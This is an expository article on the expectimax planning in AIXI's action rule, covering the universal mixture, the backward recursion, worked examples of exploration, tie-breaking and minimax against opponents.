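# Expectimax planning in AIXI's action rule

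## AIXI and what its action rule maximises

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that learns to act in an environment it does not know. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. It is a reinforcement learning agent, meaning that it acts, receives observations and numerical rewards, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. AIXI combines two older theories: Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts data from an unknown source, and sequential decision theory, which turns predictions into actions. No algorithm can compute AIXI's actions exactly, so it serves as a theoretical ideal. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) calls it the best understood formal limit of machine intelligence.

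A single formula, the action rule, defines the whole AIXI agent. It takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. The planning part is an expectimax, which takes a maximum wherever the agent chooses and a probability-weighted average wherever the environment responds.

### The cycle of action and percept

At each time step $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$, the agent sends an action $a_k$ to the environment, which sends back a percept $e_k = (o_k, r_k)$, made up of an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gives a limb movement as an example of an action and a camera image as an example of an observation. The reward is a number, and it can be uninformative for long stretches. In chess, for example, it might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The lifetime $m$ is the last step whose reward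 counts.

The history $h_{<k} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$ is the record of actions and percepts before step $k$. A policy assigns an action to every possible history. The environment returns percepts in response to actions. A deterministic environment is a program $q$ that reads actions and prints percepts, while a stochastic environment is a set of probabilities $\mu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k)$ for the next percept, given the history and the current action. In both cases, a percept may depend on the entire history and the current action, but not on future actions.

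*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2007) models the agent and the environment as two Turing machines that share two tapes. The agent writes an action on one tape for the environment to read, and the environment then writes a percept on the other for the agent to read. Each machine also has a private work tape. Without the reward, the labels "agent" and "environment" could be swapped. Hutter's reason for adding the reward is that humans will eventually be the environment the agent communicates with, and they want to dictate what is good and what is bad.

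### The formula, part by part

In its simplest version, AIXI's action in step $k$ is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The shorthand $a_{1:m}$ stands for $a_1 \ldots a_m$, and $e_{1:m}$ for $e_1 \ldots e_m$. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a fixed computer that can run any program, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$ in bits. The actions and percepts before step $k$ have already happened, so they keep their actual values. The maxima and sums range over possible actions and percepts from step $k$ onwards.

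The opening $\arg\max$ returns the action $a_k$ that makes the rest of the line largest, whereas a plain $\max$ would return the largest value itself. If two actions tie, any fixed convention will do; Hutter suggests taking the first in lexicographic order. The sum over $e_k$ runs through every percept that could follow that action. For each of those percepts separately, the next $\max$ finds the best action $a_{k+1}$, the sum after it runs through the percepts that could follow, and so on, alternating until step $m$. This gives a complete sequence of actions and percepts up to step $m$. The square bracket adds up the rewards in that sequence from the current step to the last. The final sum gives the sequence its weight by adding up $2^{-\text{length}}$ over every program that would print exactly these percepts in response to exactly these actions.

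With only two steps left the rule shrinks to something one can say in a breath. Write $w$ for the weight of a future:

$$a_{m-1} = \arg\max_{a_{m-1}}\sum_{e_{m-1}}\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;[\,r_{m-1}+r_m\,]\;w$$

With two actions left, the agent chooses the $a_{m-1}$ that gives the largest weighted total of the two remaining rewards, assuming it will follow each possible percept $e_{m-1}$ with the best last action for that percept. The second maximum stands to the right of the first sum because the agent will have seen $e_{m-1}$ before it chooses $a_m$, so its choice can depend on that percept.

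The bracket contains a sum of rewards because an agent that maximised only the next reward would act badly in almost every environment. Hutter's example is again chess, with one move per step and a reward only for winning the game. Such an agent would have no basis for choosing a move until it could win on that move. More frequent rewards, such as for the number of pieces on the board, would not solve the problem, because an agent that maximises the immediate count also plays very bad chess.

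The original papers use different notation. Hutter's 2000 and 2007 papers use $y$ for actions and $x$ for percepts, put dots over symbols for the history that has actually occurred, and underline the arguments of a probability that are not conditions. The 2000 paper also calls reward "credit", written $c$, and uses $T$ for lifetime. More recent work tends to use $a$ and $e$, as in *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which also uses $t$ for the current step and multiplies later rewards by a discount factor. In *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (2024), $m$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, so planning at time $t$ extends to $t+m$. In the formula above, $m$ is the last step, so the agent looks ahead $m-k+1$ steps, and this number shrinks as $k$ increases.

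### The universal mixture

The last sum in the formula is AIXI's predictor, the universal mixture, written with the Greek letter xi:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) := \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The double bar separates the percepts, which have probabilities, from the actions, which are given. Hutter first called the agent AIξ, and "AIXI" is the same name with the Greek letter spelled out.

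The agent learns entirely through the condition under the sum. A program counts only if it reproduces the whole percept string, and the first $k-1$ percepts of that string are the ones the agent received. A program that would have printed anything else at any past step is therefore permanently excluded. Each additional bit of length halves a remaining program's weight. Hutter traces the retention of all consistent programs to Epicurus, who taught that one should keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and the preference for shorter ones to Ockham, who would select the simplest.

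Suppose there were only three programs, of 3, 5 and 6 bits, with weights 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. The shortest starts with 8/11 of the total weight. Now suppose the first percept contradicts this program and rules it out. The other two keep their weights, but their shares of the remaining total become 2/3 and 1/3. If the two remaining programs predict the same percept after some action, AIXI treats that percept as certain when planning. If they disagree, the 5-bit program's percept gets probability 2/3 and the other gets 1/3.

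The weights in the formula are not divided by their total, and they need not be. The conditional probability of a future, given the history, is

$$\xi(e_{k:m} \mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m}) = \frac{\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})}{\xi(e_{<k}\,\|\,a_{<k})}$$

and the denominator contains only the past. In the toy case it is 3/64, whichever action the agent is considering. Dividing by it would scale every candidate's score by the same positive factor and leave the winner in place. What the rule maximises is therefore the expected reward sum from step $k$ to step $m$, which is the value, with $\xi$ supplying the expectation. (The conditional probabilities of $\xi$ can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop printing percepts. Strictly, $\xi$ is a semimeasure and not a probability measure.)

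Every $q$ in the sum is deterministic, yet the mixture also covers environments with real chance in them. A coin-tossing environment, for instance, is equivalent to a blend of deterministic ones, each with its own sequence of heads and tails written in. Hutter also gives a version that mixes the stochastic environments directly:

$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) \approx \sum_{\rho}2^{-K(\rho)}\,\rho(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

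Here $\rho$ runs over all semimeasures that some program can approximate from below and that respect the order of actions and percepts, and $K(\rho)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\rho$. The two versions agree up to a constant factor, but they could still rank two closely matched actions differently. Recent papers, including *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), mostly start from the second version.

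The position of the sum over environments affects what the action rule maximises. *Quantum AIXI* places this sum right after the first $\arg\max$, to the left of all the later maxima. Read literally, this formula chooses the best later actions separately for each candidate environment, as if the agent learned which environment was the true one immediately after its first move. In Hutter's rule, the sum over programs is innermost, so a later action can depend only on the percepts the agent has seen by then.

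### AIμ, which knows its environment, and AIXI, which does not

Much of the theory compares AIXI with a better-informed agent called AIμ. AIμ uses the same alternation of maxima and sums and the same bracket, but its weights are the true probabilities of the environment:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\;\mu(e_{k:m} \mid h_{<k}\,a_{k:m})$$

AIμ is defined so that no policy has a higher expected reward in $\mu$. Hutter presents this half of the theory as just sequential decision theory in new notation. Replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$ gives AIXI. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes AIXI as the optimal policy in the mixture environment $\xi$, and so the Bayes-optimal agent for the prior that $\xi$ encodes.

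There is an equivalent way to write the rule that shows more directly what AIXI is optimising. Let $V^{pq}_{km}$ be the total reward from step $k$ to step $m$ when policy $p$ meets program $q$. Take every policy that agrees with the actions so far, score it by

$$\sum_{q\ \text{consistent with}\ h_{<k}}2^{-\ell(q)}\;V^{pq}_{km}$$

and do what the best-scoring policy does next. Hutter showed that this gives the same actions as the long formula. A policy is free to respond differently to each percept, so finding the best policy comes to the same thing as finding the best action separately after each percept, which is what the nested maxima do.

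AIXI is optimal in the sense that it has the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. Genewein and colleagues point out that it does not have the highest reward in every environment. An agent built for a particular environment can earn more reward there, and AIμ is the extreme case.

Hutter justifies replacing $\mu$ with $\xi$ on the grounds that, if $\mu$ is computable, the predictions of $\xi$ converge to those of $\mu$ with $\mu$-probability 1 as the history grows. He notes that this does not establish that AIXI's behaviour converges to AIμ's, and later work found that it need not. The definition of AIXI leaves open which universal machine $U$ to use, and hence which programs are short. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites results by Jan Leike, Hutter and Laurent Orseau showing that a bad choice of universal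 prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal action.

### The finiteness assumptions

For the maxima and sums to make sense, Hutter assumes finite sets of percepts and actions, rewards between 0 and some fixed $r_{\max}$, and a finite $m$. A finite set of actions guarantees that some action attains each maximum. Finitely many percepts and bounded rewards guarantee that the expectations exist. A finite $m$ avoids an infinite reward sum, which may have no limit and may make comparisons between policies meaningless. Hutter requires nonnegative rewards for a narrower purpose, to make a time-bounded variant of AIXI work. His chess example does not meet this requirement, since it assigns a reward of −1 for a loss.

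The sets of actions and percepts are finite but can be very large. Hutter has in mind an agent at least as complex as a human being, with actions and percepts about $2^{16}$ bits long, a lifetime of up to $2^{32}$ steps, and some $2^{65536}$ possible pairs of action and percept. At those sizes the agent cannot try every action or meet every percept, and it can hardly count on meeting the same percept twice. Hand-worked examples with two actions and two percepts satisfy the assumptions but are far smaller than the cases the definition is meant for.

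### Where the rule comes from

The planning half is the older one. Hutter notes that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory already contains expectimax as a special case. Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, gave the general method for making a series of decisions in which each outcome guides the next choice. He observed that listing all possible sequences of decisions and comparing their returns becomes impractical after a moderate number of stages, and virtually impossible when outcomes are random. It is enough to know what to decide now in each situation that might arise. The justification is his principle of optimality, under which the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state the first decision led to, whatever that decision was. For a random process with $N$ stages, the principle yields an equation in which the best return is the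 maximum, over first decisions, of the expected best return from the remaining $N-1$ stages. Hutter's papers cite Bellman's 1957 book, *Dynamic Programming*. In AIXI, the whole history takes the place of Bellman's state.

Expectimax takes its name and its tree from game-playing programs. Hutter cites a 1966 paper by Donald Michie on game-playing and game-learning automata, where the problem was to choose moves in games that involve chance.

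In 1964, Solomonoff defined the universal prior of a string as the probability that a universal machine, given coin flips as its program, prints output that begins with that string. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, which is the source of AIXI's weights. In Solomonoff's setting, predictions do not affect the data that come next. In 2000, Hutter let the programs read actions as well as print percepts, and used the resulting mixture in Bellman's equations in place of the environment's known probabilities.

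## Working out the best action from the last step back

The value of an action at step $k$ depends on what the agent will do later, so we evaluate the action rule from right to left, working out the later choices first. The last choice is the easiest because no reward counts after step $m$.

### The recursion

In his 2007 paper, Hutter defines the value by a recursion that runs backwards in time. Let $V_k(h_{<k})$ be the largest expected reward sum from step $k$ to step $m$ that the agent can still obtain after the history $h_{<k}$. Let $V_k(h_{<k}a_k)$ be the same quantity when the agent has already chosen $a_k$ and is waiting for the percept. The recursion starts just beyond the last step, where there is nothing left to earn:

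$$V_{m+1}(h_{<m+1}) := 0$$

Every earlier step takes an average over percepts and then a maximum over actions:

$$V_k(h_{<k}a_k)=\sum_{e_k}\mu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)\,\bigl[\,r_k+V_{k+1}(h_{<k}a_ke_k)\,\bigr]$$

$$V_k(h_{<k})=\max_{a_k}V_k(h_{<k}a_k)$$

At the current step, the agent takes the action that attains this maximum, $a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}V_k(h_{<k}a_k)$. The agent that uses the true probabilities $\mu$ is called AIμ. AIXI replaces $\mu$ with the conditional probabilities of the universal mixture $\xi$. The value leaves out rewards from before step $k$ because no action can change them.

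The equations describe a tree with two kinds of node. At an action node the agent is about to act, and the branches are its possible actions. At a percept node it has just acted, and the branches are the percepts that might follow. To evaluate the tree by hand:

1. Draw every sequence of actions and percepts from step $k$ to step $m$, and write 0 at each end point.
2. At each percept node of step $m$, take each branch in turn, add its reward to the value at its end, and multiply by the probability of that percept. The sum over the branches is the value of the node.
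3. At each action node of step $m$, keep the largest value among the actions.
4. Repeat the averaging and maximising for step $m-1$, using the values just found, and continue back to step $k$.
5. At the action node of step $k$, return the action with the largest value.

The agent carries out only this action. It repeats the calculation from step $k+1$ when it receives the real percept. If $m$ stays the same, the new calculation gives the same continuation that the old one found for that percept.

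The probabilities at a node must be conditional on the whole path that leads to it, including the imagined percepts. The history has to grow during the search because at a hypothetical future step the agent will have information it lacks now. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010), who built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, single this out as the main subtlety of their tree search in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*.

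### An example with two programs

Suppose that only two programs remain consistent with the history. The agent has two actions, L and R, and each percept consists of a reward with no further observation. The programs behave in the same way at every step:

| Program | Length | Weight | Share of total | L pays | R pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 2 bits | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $q_2$ | 3 bits | 1/8 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 1 |

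L is the safe action, with the same reward under both programs. R is a gamble that gives no reward if the shorter program is the true one.

With one step left, the tree has a single action node. L is worth 0.4 and R is worth $\tfrac23\cdot 0+\tfrac13\cdot 1=0.333$, so the agent chooses L.

With two steps left, there are three situations in which the agent might find itself before its last action. If it starts with L, it receives 0.4 whichever program is true. Both programs remain, their shares are still 2/3 and 1/3, and the best last action is L again, worth 0.4. If it starts with R and receives 0, then $q_2$ drops out and $q_1$ is certainly true, so the best last action is L, worth 0.4. If it starts with R and receives 1, then $q_2$ is certainly true, and the best last action is R, worth 1. The values of the two first actions follow:

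$$V(\text{L})=0.4+0.4=0.8$$

$$V(\text{R})=\tfrac23\,(0+0.4)+\tfrac13\,(1+1)=0.933$$

The agent now chooses R. The immediate expected reward of R is still 0.333, lower than that of L, but the agent learns from the result which program is true and can use this on the next step. With only one step left, it would learn this too late to use it. Genewein and colleagues point out more generally that AIXI has no separate bonus for novelty, so it takes exploratory actions only where it expects them to be useful.

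Adding a third step takes little extra work because the two-step values are already computed. After L, the agent faces the two-step problem just solved, so L is worth $0.4+0.933=1.333$. After R, the agent knows the program, and the two remaining steps are worth 0.8 under $q_1$ and 2 under $q_2$. R is therefore worth $\tfrac23\cdot 0.8+\tfrac13\cdot(1+2)=1.533$. Its lead over L grows from 0.133 with two steps to 0.2 with three.

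The example can also test an approximate planner. Suppose a planner kept the shares at 2/3 and 1/3 throughout the tree instead of updating them after imagined percepts. In the two-step problem it would judge L the best last action in every case, give R a value of $0.333+0.4=0.733$, and choose L. It would get the first action wrong even if its search were exhaustive and its current beliefs were correct.

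### From the recursion to the alternating formula

The recursion adds each reward at the step where it arrives, while the action rule collects all the rewards in one bracket at the end. To get from one to the other, take the case with two steps left and write $h$ for the history so far. The recursion gives

$$\max_{a_{m-1}}\sum_{e_{m-1}}\mu(e_{m-1}\mid h\,a_{m-1})\Bigl[\,r_{m-1}+\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\mu(e_m\mid h\,a_{m-1}e_{m-1}a_m)\;r_m\Bigr]$$

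By the time the agent chooses $a_m$, it has already received $r_{m-1}$, so for the inner maximum and sum this reward is a constant. Adding a constant to every option leaves the best option in place, and averaging a constant with probabilities that add up to 1 returns the same constant. So $r_{m-1}$ can move inside and stand next to $r_m$. The probability of $e_{m-1}$ can move inside as well, because multiplying every option by the same nonnegative number does not change which one is best. There it joins the probability of $e_m$, and their product is the probability of the two percepts together:

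$$\max_{a_{m-1}}\sum_{e_{m-1}}\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_{m-1}+r_m\,]\;\mu(e_{m-1:m}\mid h\,a_{m-1:m})$$

Doing the same at every earlier step produces the full alternating formula. One of these moves requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The conditional probabilities of $\xi$ can add up to less, in which case the recursion and the alternating formula may give different values. Both programs in the example always return a percept, so the recursion and the formula agree there.

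AIXI's formula uses raw weights such as 1/4 and 1/8 where the calculation above used shares. At the current step both lead to the same choice, because they differ only by a common factor. Each node further down the tree has its own total weight, but the totals of the intermediate nodes cancel along every path, however long. For example, the total is 3/8 before the agent acts. After R and a reward of 0, only $q_1$ remains and the total is 1/4. The probability of this percept is therefore $\tfrac14\div\tfrac38$, and the probability of whatever $q_1$ prints next is $\tfrac14\div\tfrac14$. Multiplying the two cancels the intermediate node's total, so the root's 3/8 is the only total left to divide by.

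A hand calculation can therefore skip all the divisions. For each complete future, it adds the weights of the programs that would print that future and multiplies the total by the future's reward sum. In the example, starting with L and continuing with L gives $\tfrac38\cdot 0.8=0.3$. Starting with R gives $\tfrac14\cdot 0.4=0.1$ from the branch with reward 0 and $\tfrac18\cdot 2=0.25$ from the branch with reward 1, for a total of 0.35. R scores higher, as before, and dividing both scores by 3/8 recovers 0.8 and 0.933. The two methods should not be mixed. For example, multiplying a raw weight by the probability of a percept that the weight already covers counts that probability twice.

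### Why the order of maxima and sums matters

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, notes that the averaging and maximising must follow chronological order if each action is to depend correctly on the history before it. The position of a maximum relative to a sum fixes what the agent knows when it makes that choice. The two-step example has a different value, and sometimes a different best first action, for each assumption about this knowledge:

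| What the agent knows at its second choice | Best first action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | L | 0.8 |
| The first percept | R | 0.933 |
| The true program, revealed after the first action | L | 1.0 |
| The true program, revealed before the first action | L under $q_1$, R under $q_2$ | 1.2 |

Only the row with the value 0.933 describes AIXI's situation. The top row is open-loop planning, in which the agent chooses both actions before it sees anything, so both maxima are to the left of both sums. Of the four possible plans, LL is worth 0.8, LR and RL are each worth 0.733, and RR is worth 0.667. No fixed sequence can use what R reveals, because the best action after R is R again if the reward was 1 and L if it was 0.

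*Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates the same difference with a short route that may be blocked on one side. An open-loop planner scores "enter, then left" and "enter, then right" separately. A closed-loop planner, which lets later actions depend on what it observes, can also score a plan of entering and then taking whichever passage is open, which raises the value of entering. According to the paper, the planners differ wherever the same actions could lead to several states. Feedback can help only in such cases, but it doesn't help in all of them. If R gave a reward of 0.3 under $q_2$ instead of 1, a first R would still reveal the program, but L would be the better last action either way, so the agent would gain nothing from knowing the program.

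Feedback can never lower the value of the best plan. *Reinforcement Learning with Multi-Step Transition Predictions* (2026) gives the reason in a comparison of its own two planning methods: an agent with feedback can still follow any fixed sequence of actions. In symbols, for any numbers $f(e,a)$,

$$\max_a\sum_e f(e,a)\;\le\;\sum_e\max_a f(e,a)$$

since a single action that has to serve for every percept does at most as well, after each percept, as the best action for that percept. Moving a sum to the left of a maximum can only raise the result or leave it unchanged.

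Choosing each action after seeing the latest percept can beat a fixed plan even when the agent knows the true environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example in which the agent knows all the probabilities and makes two moves, each up or down. Moving down first guarantees 20. Moving up first leads to one of two states, decided by a fair coin toss. In one state the second move must be up to earn 30, and in the other it must be down. The wrong move earns nothing. An open-loop plan, which fixes both moves in advance, is therefore worth only 15 if it starts with up, so the best such plan starts with down. An agent that can see which state it has reached moves up first and earns 30 every time. A percept node in the expectimax tree averages over coin tosses and over uncertainty about the program in the same way.

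If the environment is deterministic and the agent knows it, choosing every action in advance works as well as choosing each one when its turn comes. Herlau (2024), in *Dynamical Programming*, points out that the agent can then work out every state its actions will lead to, so it gains nothing by delaying a choice. Each sum over percepts then has a single term. AIXI is rarely in this position because, although each of its programs is deterministic, it does not know which one is the true one.

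The value of 1.0 comes from the formula in *Quantum AIXI*, whose misplaced sum lets the agent assume that it will know the true program at its second choice, whatever it did at the first. L then looks best because it gives 0.4 now and an expected $\tfrac23\cdot 0.4+\tfrac13\cdot 1=0.6$ afterwards, while R gives 0.333 now and the same 0.6 afterwards. Since the agent expects to learn the true program either way, it has no reason to accept R's lower immediate reward. But an agent that chooses L receives 0.4, learns nothing, and ends up with 0.8 in total. The misplaced sum therefore both inflates the value and leads to the wrong action in this example.

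If the agent knew the true program from the start, it would play L twice under $q_1$, earning 0.8, and R twice under $q_2$, earning 2. The average is $\tfrac23\cdot 0.8+\tfrac13\cdot 2=1.2$. No policy that has to learn which program is true can exceed this average. *DESPOT* (2016), a paper on planning when the agent cannot see the full state, obtains an upper bound in the same way, by solving the problem as if the state were visible and then averaging the results over the states the agent considers possible.

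The gain from complete foresight is 1.2 − 0.933 = 0.267. According to *The Optimizer's Windfall* (2026), the term for such a gain in stochastic programming is the expected value of perfect information. Under $q_2$, the exploring agent and the agent with complete foresight both play R twice, so the whole gain comes from $q_1$. Under $q_1$, which has probability 2/3, the exploring agent gives up 0.4 on its first step to find out what the other agent already knew. In the coin-toss example the gain is zero, because the agent sees the state in time and gives up no reward to see it.

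### Step-by-step choices and whole policies

Hutter states as a theorem in his 2007 paper that the nested maxima are equivalent to a single maximisation over complete policies. He proved this for a case with two remaining steps in his first paper on AIXI, from 2000.

The proof begins with the score of a policy, which is a sum over programs of each program's weight times the total reward it would give. Hutter groups the programs by the percepts they would return to this policy. All programs in a group give the same rewards, so the reward sum factors out, leaving a sum of weights. That sum is the (unnormalised) probability of the percepts, as it appears in the alternating formula.

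The next observation is that, with two steps left, only two features of a policy matter: its next action, and a function that assigns a last action to each percept that might come in between. If $f(e,a)$ is the contribution to the score when percept $e$ comes and the agent answers with $a$, the best response function $a(\cdot)$ satisfies

$$\max_{a(\cdot)}\sum_e f(e,a(e))=\sum_e\max_a f(e,a)$$

The function may take a different value for each percept $e$, and its value for one percept doesn't affect the terms for the others. Picking the best function is therefore the same as picking the best action separately for each percept. With more steps, the same argument is repeated and only the notation gets longer.

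In the example, after a first R and a reward of 0, L makes a raw contribution of 0.1 and R contributes 0. After a first R and a reward of 1, L contributes $\tfrac18\cdot 1.4=0.175$ and R contributes 0.25. The four response functions have totals of 0.275, 0.35, 0.175 and 0.25. We can find the largest, 0.35, without computing all four totals by adding the larger contribution after each percept, 0.1 and 0.25.

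Counting the first action as well, the example has six different contingent plans, compared with four fixed sequences. Divided by 3/8, their values are:

| First action | Next action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0.8 |
| L | R | 0.733 |
| R | L after 0, L after 1 | 0.733 |
| R | L after 0, R after 1 | 0.933 |
| R | R after 0, L after 1 | 0.467 |
| R | R after 0, R after 1 | 0.667 |

Four of these six contingent plans are the open-loop plans in another form, and the other two choose the second action based on the reward. The best and worst plans are both among those two. There are only six plans because only one percept can follow L. If two percepts could follow either action, there would be $2\cdot 2^2=8$. Complete policies outnumber contingent plans because a policy must also assign actions to histories its own actions rule out, such as what to do after R if it always opens with L. These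 extra assignments don't affect the value. This example has $2\cdot 2^3=16$ complete policies, with two options for the first action and two for the second action after each of the three possible histories.

The equivalence saves a great deal of work. With two actions and two possible percepts at every step, there are $2^{2^n-1}$ contingent plans over $n$ steps, while the tree has $4^n$ end points. For two steps that makes 8 plans and 16 end points, but for five steps it makes more than two billion plans and only 1,024 end points. Hutter uses the policy form for theoretical arguments and the alternating and recursive forms for explicit calculations.

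Ordinary planning problems allow a further saving that AIXI cannot use. Herlau gives the example of a shop that orders zero, one or two units at each of three decisions, with demand also between zero and two. At the last decision with an empty shelf, the expected costs of ordering zero, one or two units are 1.5, 1.3 and 3.1, so the shop orders one, no matter how the shelf came to be empty. With three possible stock levels at each decision, nine such comparisons solve the whole problem, whereas a full tree from one starting level has $9^3=729$ end points. AIXI's recursion runs over complete histories, and its branches never merge because no complete history occurs twice.

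### Ties

When two actions have exactly the same value, the tie-breaking rule doesn't affect earlier steps, because the maximum passed back is the same either way.

Adding a third program to the example, 3 bits long and behaving exactly like $q_1$, produces a tie. The programs that give no reward for R now have a combined weight of $\tfrac14+\tfrac18=\tfrac38$, against $\tfrac18$ for $q_2$, and so a share of 3/4. With two steps left, R is worth $\tfrac34\cdot 0.4+\tfrac14\cdot 2=0.8$, the same as L. If the share were 0.74, R would be worth 0.816 and would be the better action; at 0.76, it would be worth 0.784 and L would be better. The best action can therefore switch abruptly even though the value of R changes smoothly with the weights. Hutter mentions this as one reason why AIXI may act differently from AIμ even when its predictions are almost as good: if two actions are nearly equal in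 value, a slight error in the probabilities can reverse their order. Choosing the wrong action in such a case loses little value.

The rule for breaking ties can determine whether an agent ever tries something new. Hutter describes an agent that has to find small values of an unknown function with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and outputs from 1 to 4, where all 16 such functions are equally likely. The agent tries input 0 and gets a 2. Input 1 has an expected output of 2.5, so an agent that looks only one step ahead will repeat input 0 forever. If the agent instead works backward to minimise the sum of outputs, its choice depends on how many tries remain. Trying input 1 adds 2.5 on average, but the agent can then use the better of the two inputs, which adds an average of 1.75 per try. With two tries left, staying with input 0 gives a total of 4, while trying input 1 first gives an expected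 total of 4.25. With four left, the totals are 8 for staying and 7.75 for trying input 1 first. With three left, both totals are 6, so the tie-breaking rule determines whether the agent ever tries input 1.

According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), the difficulty with tied actions is establishing that they tie. Once an agent knows this, choosing between them is trivial.

### When the environment is an opponent

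In a two-player game such as chess, the percepts include the moves of an opponent who wants the agent to lose. The standard method for such games is minimax, which takes a maximum at the player's own moves and a minimum at the opponent's. AIXI's rule has no explicit minima, but Hutter shows that they arise from it if the opponent plays perfectly.

Take a game of $n$ rounds, in each of which the agent makes a move $a_k$ and the opponent answers with $o_k$. All rewards are 0 until the end, when the agent receives the score $G$ of the finished game, for example +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Set $m=n$. AIμ knows that the opponent is a perfect minimax player, so $\mu$ gives probability 1 to the opponent's best reply and 0 to every other. The best last reply is the one that makes $G$ smallest, and in the sum over $o_n$ only this reply contributes:

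$$\sum_{o_n}\mu(o_n\mid\ldots a_n)\;G(\ldots a_no_n)=\min_{o_n}G(\ldots a_no_n)$$

The last average has become a minimum. The same replacement then works for the round before, and so on back to the current one, until the action rule reads

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\min_{o_k}\cdots\max_{a_n}\min_{o_n}G$$

which is the minimax strategy. Historically the borrowing went the other way. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes the alternating definition of value as the natural adaptation of minimax search to environments that involve chance.

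The averages reduce to minima because of how the opponent plays, not because the rule assumes the worst case, so they don't reduce to minima against a weaker opponent. Suppose that in the last round the agent can either play a safe move that draws or set a trap that loses if the opponent finds the right reply and wins otherwise. A minimax player always takes the draw. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and the opponent finds the right reply with probability $p$, the trap is worth $(1-p)-p=1-2p$. An expectimax player therefore sets the trap whenever $p$ is below one half.

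AIXI has to estimate $p$ from the programs that are still consistent with the history. Some of these programs model a perfect opponent, and others model opponents who make various kinds of mistakes. When the opponent first makes an imperfect move, the programs that model a perfect opponent drop out of the mixture, and those that predicted the mistake gain weight. If they also predict the kind of mistake the trap requires, the value of the trap rises. Hutter expects AIXI to detect and exploit an opponent's weakness in this way. He contrasts this with classical equilibrium theory, which does not allow for players of limited rationality.

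Hutter describes only informally how AIXI would reach that stage, and he has no quantitative results for it. At the start AIXI does not know the rules. If illegal moves lose the game at once, it would quickly learn to avoid them. It would then learn to recognise losing positions and put off defeat, and eventually to win. It cannot learn this from a single game, because the only informative reward comes when the game is over. Even over many games, each result of win, draw or loss provides at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of information, and much less while AIXI loses almost every time. He therefore suggests rewarding good moves during the game, or starting with simpler games.

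Playing a series of games can also change the optimal strategy. If the games are independent and all have the same fixed length, AIμ plays minimax in each one, as long as it looks ahead at least one full game. If the games vary in length and only the total number of moves is fixed, the stronger player benefits from finishing quickly, which leaves more moves for other games. Hutter remarks that it might even prefer a quick draw to a long win, while the weaker player tries to prolong each game to lose fewer.

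## Why the reward sum starts at the current step

When the agent chooses its action at step $k$, it has already received the rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_{k-1}$, and the bracket in the action rule leaves them out. Putting them back would not change the action. Write $R$ for their sum. Nothing the agent does now can alter $R$, so every possible future has a lifetime total of $R$ plus the rewards from $k$ to $m$. For any way of continuing, the expected lifetime total is

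$$\sum_{e_{k:m}}\mu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}a_{k:m})\,[\,R+r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]=R+\sum_{e_{k:m}}\mu(e_{k:m}\mid h_{<k}a_{k:m})\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]$$

because the probabilities of all the futures add up to 1. (The conditional probabilities of $\xi$ may add up to less, and then this step can fail.) Every action's value rises by the same $R$, and the $\arg\max$ stays where it was.

In the example with the safe action L and the gamble R, L is worth 0.8 and R is worth 0.933 with two steps left. If the agent has already played L three times and earned 1.2, counting that reward raises the values to 2.0 and 2.133, and R still leads by 0.133.

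Past rewards still matter as evidence about which program is the true one. A reward of 0 after playing R adds nothing to any total, but it rules out $q_2$.

### Replanning and the original plan

AIXI works out a new maximum at every step, and each time the sum is one reward shorter. It might seem that the agent at step 50 is pursuing a different goal from the agent at step 1. If $m$ is fixed, it is not. The expected lifetime total of a policy $p$ can be split at any step $k$:

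$$V_1^p=\sum_{h_{<k}}P^p(h_{<k})\,\bigl[\,R(h_{<k})+V_k^p(h_{<k})\,\bigr]$$

Here $P^p(h_{<k})$ is the probability that $p$ leads to the history $h_{<k}$, and $R(h_{<k})$ is the reward collected along the way. Suppose $p$ is the best policy at step 1, but another continuation has a higher value after some history that $p$ can reach. Switching to that continuation after that history only would raise one term of the sum and leave the others unchanged, so $p$ was not the best policy. A policy that is best at step 1 thus remains best after every history it can lead to, and an agent that recalculates may switch to an equally good continuation but cannot find a better one.

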